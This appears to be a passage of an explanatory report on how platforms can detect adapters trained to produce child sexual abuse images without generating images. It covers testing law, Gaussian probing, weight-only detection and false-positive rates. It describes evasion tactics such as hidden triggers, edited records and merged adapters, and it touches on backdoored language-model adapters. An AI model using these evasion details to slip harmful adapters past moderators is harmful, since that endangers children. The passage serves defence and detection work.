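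Prosecutors might not need a separate offence if a model's weights counted as images. Official guidance in both jurisdictions treats data that someone can convert into an image as equivalent to the image, which stops offenders from hiding pictures in a compressed file. But a compressed file always gives back the same pictures, whereas a model can produce new ones and usually can't reproduce its training pictures exactly. Mai and colleagues cite a study that recovered only 109 near-copies from 350,000 of the most duplicated training images. The argument for treating weights as images might be stronger for an adapter trained on a few pictures, but this research has mostly examined base models.

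### Who may test a model

Laws against abuse images also restrict people who want to find out whether a model can make them. In the United States, deliberately prompting a model for child sexual abuse images is illegal even when the purpose is safety testing. Kale and colleagues set out what different groups may do:

| Group | Hold abuse images | Train a system on them | Generate them |
|---|---|---|---|
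| General public | No | No | No |
| AI developers and hosts | No, with narrow exceptions | No, with narrow exceptions | No |
| Reporting hotlines such as NCMEC | Yes | Yes | No |
| Law enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Police can test a model directly but may lack the money or technical staff, while the companies with the expertise aren't allowed to. US developers report testing harmless stand-ins or avoiding such tests. Mai and colleagues found no federal or state exemption in the US that would let an approved organisation test for this material.

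Section 111 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the government create a legal defence for people it authorises to test technology. These testers could investigate whether someone built a model to produce prohibited material, or whether a general model could produce it. A government press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. The defence could cover offences concerning intimate images of adults as well as child abuse images.

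Ministers have to make regulations before anyone can be authorised under the section. According to the government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), Parliament must approve these regulations in draft. The regulations can attach conditions to each authorisation and make it an offence to break them. Mai and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the government was still putting the defence into practice.

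Authorised testing would help most with general models, because their developers could check a safeguard before release instead of relying on a stand-in concept, such as a child with glasses. It would also show whether results with stand-ins predict the real risk. But staff would have to look at some of the images, and Kale and colleagues warn that exposure to this material can cause lasting trauma. Even with a working defence, a platform would have good reason to screen uploaded adapters without generating any images.

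## Detecting a harmful adapter without generating images

A platform that hosts adapters may have to judge whether a newly uploaded one was trained to produce child sexual abuse images. Moderators can't test the adapter by running it, because generating such images may be a crime even in a safety test. They can't rely on the description either, because the uploader wrote it. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) points out that the uploader may also have disguised the prompts that produce the images. It proposes combining several kinds of check but leaves the experiments to future work.

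Civitai has reported that users trained hundreds of thousands of new adapters in a single month (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, *Evaluation without Generation*, 2026). If a platform can't screen adapters when they are uploaded, it learns of a harmful one only when somebody reports it, and by then other people may have copied it.

### What an adapter's records reveal

In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute examined how much a moderator could learn about an adapter without opening its weights. They collected the descriptions and file records of 63,288 image adapters on one large platform. About 21% of the adapters had a detailed record that covered training settings, captions and trigger words. Another 45% had records that listed little more than the base model, the length of training and a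 single trigger word. The amount of detail depends mainly on the software used to train the adapter.

Even a detailed record rarely reveals an adapter's hidden purpose. Of the 13,224 adapters with a detailed record, 12.4% used a rare trigger word, which is normal for an adapter that teaches a model a new subject. Only 22 combined a rare trigger with extra training to keep the model's other output normal. Those 22 may include harmless adapters, because honest users personalise models in the same way, and the count could miss backdoors because an attacker can edit or delete the record.

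A moderator could instead examine the adapter's weights. TRACER, the method for identifying erased concepts, has to subtract the original model's weights from the edited model's, but an adapter file contains only the difference.

### Gaussian probing

Suriyakumar and colleagues published their method, Gaussian probing, in April 2026. They developed it with Thorn, a child-safety non-profit. It works in four steps:

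1. The auditor loads the adapter into its base model and draws random latents from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, the same kind of noise from which ordinary generation starts. There is no prompt.
2. The denoiser runs for 30 steps on each random latent, and the software records the activations in a few chosen layers.
3. The software averages these activations over all the steps and all the random latents, which gives one list of numbers for the adapter.
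4. A simple linear classifier, trained on adapters whose contents are known, assigns the list to a category.

In symbols, the list of numbers for an adapter $\Delta$ is

$$\Phi(\Delta)=\frac{1}{mT}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H^{(t)}(\Delta;\nu_j)$$

where $\nu_j$ is the $j$-th random latent, $m$ is the number of latents, $T$ is the number of steps, and $H^{(t)}$ is the activation at step $t$. The effects of any particular latent tend to average out, while a consistent effect of the adapter remains.

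An adapter usually changes the weights only slightly, so its effect on an activation is roughly linear:

$$H^{(t)}(\Delta;\nu)-H^{(t)}(0;\nu)\approx J_t(\nu)\,\mathrm{vec}(\Delta)$$

Here $\mathrm{vec}(\Delta)$ lists all the weight changes, and $J_t(\nu)$ describes how sensitive the activation is to each of them. Changes that barely affect the model's calculations therefore barely affect the result, whereas a classifier that works on raw weights treats them like any others. Suriyakumar and colleagues also prove that the average converges as the number of random latents grows, but only experiments can show whether harmful and harmless adapters have different averages.

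Two alternatives would be harder to use lawfully. An earlier method also audits adapters without generating images, but it needs a few example pictures of the target concept, and ordinary auditors cannot lawfully hold pictures of child abuse. An auditor could also optimise the inputs to make harmful adapters stand out more clearly, but Suriyakumar and colleagues avoided this because the search might lead to abuse images or count as intent to make them.

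Gaussian probing runs the denoiser but never decodes the partly denoised latents into pictures. The law may treat data that can be converted into an image as an image, so a platform may need legal advice about these latents, even if it deletes them immediately.

### Content or training habits?

Suriyakumar and colleagues first tested the method on adult pornography. They trained 1,000 adapters on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on pornography, across three base models: Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and FLUX.1-dev. They randomly varied the rank, learning rate, amount of data and other settings so that a classifier couldn't rely on them to tell the two classes apart. For comparison, they trained a second classifier on a compressed version of the raw weights.

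Both classifiers were almost perfect when the test adapters came from the same datasets as the training adapters. Suriyakumar and colleagues treat this as an upper bound on performance, because adapters on a real platform vary much more. In a harder test, they trained the classifiers without adapters from one ordinary dataset and one pornographic dataset, then tested them on adapters made from those two. Both classifiers still worked well. Raw weights did better on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, and Gaussian probing did better on SDXL.

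The team argues that the raw-weight classifier had an unfair advantage because it was recognising datasets. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, it could distinguish adapters trained on two different collections of ordinary pictures, while Gaussian probing was close to chance. On SDXL, Gaussian probing also picked up some differences between datasets. The argument is incomplete, because recognising familiar datasets doesn't easily explain a better score on unfamiliar ones.

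A test on about 1,000 SDXL adapters from Civitai gives better evidence. The sexual adapters tended to have a higher rank (a median of 64, versus 32) and a higher learning rate, which suggests larger changes to the weights. A classifier given only the size of each layer's change did about as well as one given the raw weights. When the team rescaled every layer's change in the test adapters to the same size, the raw-weight classifier's AUROC (the AUC of earlier sections) fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while Gaussian probing's rose from 0.924 to 0.943. Gaussian probing therefore doesn't depend on size as a shortcut, although it may depend on others.

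### Eighteen, 34 and 74 abuse adapters

The team also tested Gaussian probing on adapters that people had made to produce child sexual abuse images. Authorised bodies kept these files throughout, and the researchers neither held nor trained any. The classifier sorted adapters into ordinary, adult sexual and abuse categories. Around 1,000 adapters from Civitai were used for the first two. The classifier found every abuse adapter on all three base models.

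| Base model | Abuse adapters tested | Random latents per adapter | Abuse adapters found | Miss rate that would still give a perfect score one time in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 512 | 18 | 15% |
| SDXL | 34 | 512 | 34 | 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 4 | 74 | 4% |

The last column follows from the sample sizes. A detector with miss rate $q$ finds all $n$ harmful adapters with probability $(1-q)^n$, which is about 5% for $q=0.15$ and $n=18$. The perfect score on Stable Diffusion 1.5 is therefore compatible with a detector that misses about one harmful adapter in seven. This assumes that the 18 files are a random sample. If a few people made most of the files with the same software, the sample provides even less information about the miss rate.

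*New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* (Zewe, 2026), MIT's own news article about the work, reports "100 percent accuracy" without giving the sample sizes. That figure is the share of abuse adapters the classifier found, and it leaves out false alarms. The classifier labelled fewer than 1% of ordinary adapters as abuse adapters on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, but 4.21% on FLUX. It also flagged about 2% to 4% of the adult sexual adapters. Some of these may not be errors, because their makers could have included abuse images in the training data, and Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend following them up.

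The higher error rate on FLUX may come partly from using only four random latents, which the team attributes to computing and security constraints. Random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so it is about 11 times as large with four latents as with 512. The errors matter because FLUX adapters made up 69% of those in the survey by Africa and colleagues.

The classifier could also have learned something about where the files came from, because the harmless adapters were from Civitai and the abuse adapters were not. Holding out whole datasets addressed this problem for adult material, but there were too few abuse adapters to do much of this testing. Suriyakumar and colleagues present the result as evidence that the categories are separable in these data, not as a claim of near-perfect detection in use.

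### Reading the weights alone

In July 2026, Africa and colleagues published a method that doesn't run the model at all. It starts from a simple picture of what an adapter does to one matrix in the model:

$$\Delta W=\gamma\,w a^\top$$

The vector $a$ is the cue that activates the change, $w$ is what the adapter adds to the layer's output, and $\gamma$ is the strength. The more closely an input $x$ matches the cue, the more of $w$ the adapter adds. For an adapter that teaches the model a particular cat, $a$ might match the cat's name and $w$ might add its markings.

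Suppose the layer has two inputs and two outputs, with $w=(0.6,0.8)$ and $a=(1,0)$. Then

$$\Delta W=\gamma\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\gamma\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0\\0.8&0\end{pmatrix}$$

A singular value decomposition of this matrix has a single nonzero component. Its left direction is $w$, its right direction is $a$, and its singular value is $|\gamma|$, because $w$ and $a$ both have length one. (The matrix here acts on column vectors, so the output is on the left. In the earlier decomposition of $W_{OV}$ it was on the right.)

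With $\gamma=1$, the first column is (0.6, 0.8). If the uploader multiplies the adapter by 4, the column becomes (2.4, 3.2), which has length 4, and dividing by the length gives (0.6, 0.8) again. Multiplying by 0.25 gives (0.15, 0.2), which has length 0.25 and the same direction. A negative factor reverses the direction, but the method treats opposite directions as the same. A different trigger word would change $a$, for example to (0, 1), which would move the numbers to the second column but leave the left direction at (0.6, 0.8).

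A real update is a sum of several such components. The method takes the strongest component's left direction, $u_1$, from each of 16 cross-attention matrices in Stable Diffusion 1.5. It joins these directions into a list of 12,480 numbers, which it gives to a simple classifier. All of this can run on an ordinary processor, without a prompt or a graphics card.

Africa and colleagues trained 957 harmless adapters, each on a single concept from one of seven categories: faces of different apparent ages, genera of living things, birds, scenes, objects, textures and land cover. The classifier recognised the category with an average AUROC of 0.976, but the test included no harmful adapters. Using the right directions instead of the left ones lowered the AUROC to 0.822, and using only the size of the change in each layer lowered it to 0.850. These results fit the idea that the subject appears mainly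 in what the adapter adds to the output.

However, most categories each came from a separate dataset, so the classifier could partly have been recognising the datasets. The team checked this with birds, which came from two sources. A classifier trained on birds from one source recognised those from the other with an AUROC of 0.77 or 0.85, depending on which source it was trained on, compared with 0.957 when it was trained on both. The weights therefore contain information about birds, but the source accounts for some of the score.

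The age test avoids this problem because all the faces came from one collection of synthetic images. The AUROC for distinguishing adapters trained on faces of children, young people and adults was 0.993. The team also compared $u_1$ with its own version of Gaussian probing.

| Test on harmless adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 | AUROC from weights ($u_1$) | AUROC from Gaussian probing |
|---|---|---|
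| Seven categories | 0.976 | 0.986 |
| Apparent age | 0.993 | 0.967 |
| Genus | 0.987 | 0.860 |

This version of Gaussian probing recorded activations from only one part of the denoiser. Suriyakumar and colleagues got better results by combining several layers, so the comparison probably understates how well their method works. Using the two methods together raised the AUROC for the seven categories to between 0.993 and 0.995, which suggests that each detects something the other misses.

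#### A hidden subject

Africa and colleagues also tested whether they could detect a subject hidden behind a trigger from the weights alone. They trained 60 adapters to depict a person of a particular apparent age only when the prompt contained a rare trigger word, and 60 others to do so without a trigger. The AUROC for age was 1.00 for the adapters without a trigger and 0.83 for those with one. Among the adapters with a trigger, it was highest for children, at 0.96, and lowest for young people, at 0.68. Africa and colleagues compare the 0.83 with a chance level of 0.33, which is the chance of guessing one of three labels correctly. The chance level for AUROC is 0.5, so the result is good but less impressive than the comparison suggests.

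The test used a simple backdoor with a conspicuous trigger. MasqLoRA, the attack by Lyu and colleagues, uses ordinary words as triggers and changes how the text encoder represents them, so it might leave different traces.

Research on language models shows that a detector's success depends heavily on which features of the weights it uses. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) reduced each adapter to 20 statistics and separated poisoned adapters from clean ones with 100% accuracy on three model families. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model read a one-page summary of each adapter's weight changes and flagged none of 48 backdoored adapters. Given a comparison of the model's outputs instead, it flagged 41, so the backdoors worked but didn't show up in the summary.

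### From harmless stand-ins to real targets

An age detector can detect that an adapter has learned children's faces, but many such adapters are harmless. A parent might train one for family portraits, or a publisher to illustrate a schoolbook. The illegal material combines a child with sexual content, and none of the adapters that Africa and colleagues trained contained that combination. Creţu and colleagues had to extrapolate in a similar way, using a child wearing glasses as a stand-in for that combination.

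Some of the results make this inference more plausible. When Africa and colleagues trained 270 adapters on different mixtures of adult and child faces, the detector's score for "child" rose steadily with the share of children, although its training data included no mixtures. They also applied the detector to 627 adapters for unrelated subjects such as birds and textures, and it didn't assign any of them to an age group with more than 70% confidence. An age detector would therefore probably send moderators few adapters for unrelated subjects such as landscapes.

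A platform could flag adapters that score highly on both an age detector and a detector for adult content. This would work if an adapter trained on the combination resembled adapters trained on each part. But training on the combination might produce a leading direction unlike either of the others, and both detectors could then give low scores. Africa and colleagues say that their results don't guarantee detection of adapters that combine children with sexual content.

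Gaussian probing has been tested on only a few real abuse adapters. The weight-only method has been tested with more careful controls, but not on any real abuse adapters. The authorised bodies that hold the 126 abuse adapters could start to test it on them by computing $u_1$ for each file, which requires no images and doesn't involve running a model.

Such a test should report results for each demographic group as well as an average. In November 2026, OpenAI published unusually detailed results for its classifier of abuse images. The classifier flagged about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported, according to Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (2026). A detector for adapters could have a similar weakness if its training examples mostly depicted one group of people.

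### Merged and combined adapters

Both methods are designed to recognise an adapter trained directly on the unwanted content. But users also merge several adapters into one file, which adds their weight changes together. The strongest direction in the merged file may then come from a harmless component. Africa and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simplified case. Checking several leading directions instead of one helps only if the harmful direction is still among them. Suriyakumar and colleagues do not study merging or combinations.

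Checking adapters one at a time doesn't establish that a combination is safe. *LoRango* (2026) shows that two adapters can each appear harmless alone and still change the picture when a user loads both.

A platform can't check every combination of adapters in advance. The 63,288 adapters in the survey would form about two billion pairs, and hundreds of millions would remain even after excluding pairs whose adapters were made for different base models. A site that generates images for its users could instead apply Gaussian probing to the combination a user selects, with all of its adapters loaded. Researchers would first have to test whether this works, and platforms still couldn't check the combinations people make from downloaded files on their own computers.

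### Most flags would be wrong

Harmful adapters are probably a small share of all uploads, so false alarms are as much of a problem here as they are for detectors of triggered prompts. Suppose a platform hosts 100,000 adapters, of which 100 are harmful, and a detector finds all 100 but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It then flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless adapters, and the share of correct flags is

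$$\frac{100}{100+0.01\times 99{,}900}=\frac{100}{1{,}099}\approx 9\%$$

The result depends heavily on the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | Harmless adapters flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 4.21% (ordinary FLUX adapters in the test of Gaussian probing) | 4,206 | 2% |
| 1% | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 50% |

The 100 harmful adapters are an assumption. If there were only 10, about one in every 100 flags from a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would be correct. A detector with a high AUROC can still have this problem, because AUROC measures how well it ranks adapters, not how many harmless ones score above the platform's chosen threshold.

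A second check would help if it made different mistakes. Suppose another detector also found every harmful adapter and, independently of the first, flagged only 1% of the 999 harmless adapters that the first had flagged. About 10 harmless adapters would then remain, and 91% of the flags would be correct. Real detectors are unlikely to be that independent. For example, Gaussian probing and the weight-only method could both wrongly flag a harmless adapter for children's portraits. Moderators can also use other evidence, such as the uploader's other files, the sample pictures and reports from users.

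The UK AI Security Institute's protocol for developers and hosting platforms recommends monitoring, access controls and procedures for responding to misuse, but lists reliable detection of abuse material in training data and model outputs as an unsolved problem. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn that automated filtering could drift into censorship without clear policies and human oversight.

The accuracy a detector needs also depends on what the platform does with a flag. Holding back 999 harmless adapters for a day or two while moderators check them does much less harm than publishing 100 harmful ones. But reporting 999 innocent people to the police would be indefensible, so a platform shouldn't accuse anyone based on a detector's score alone.
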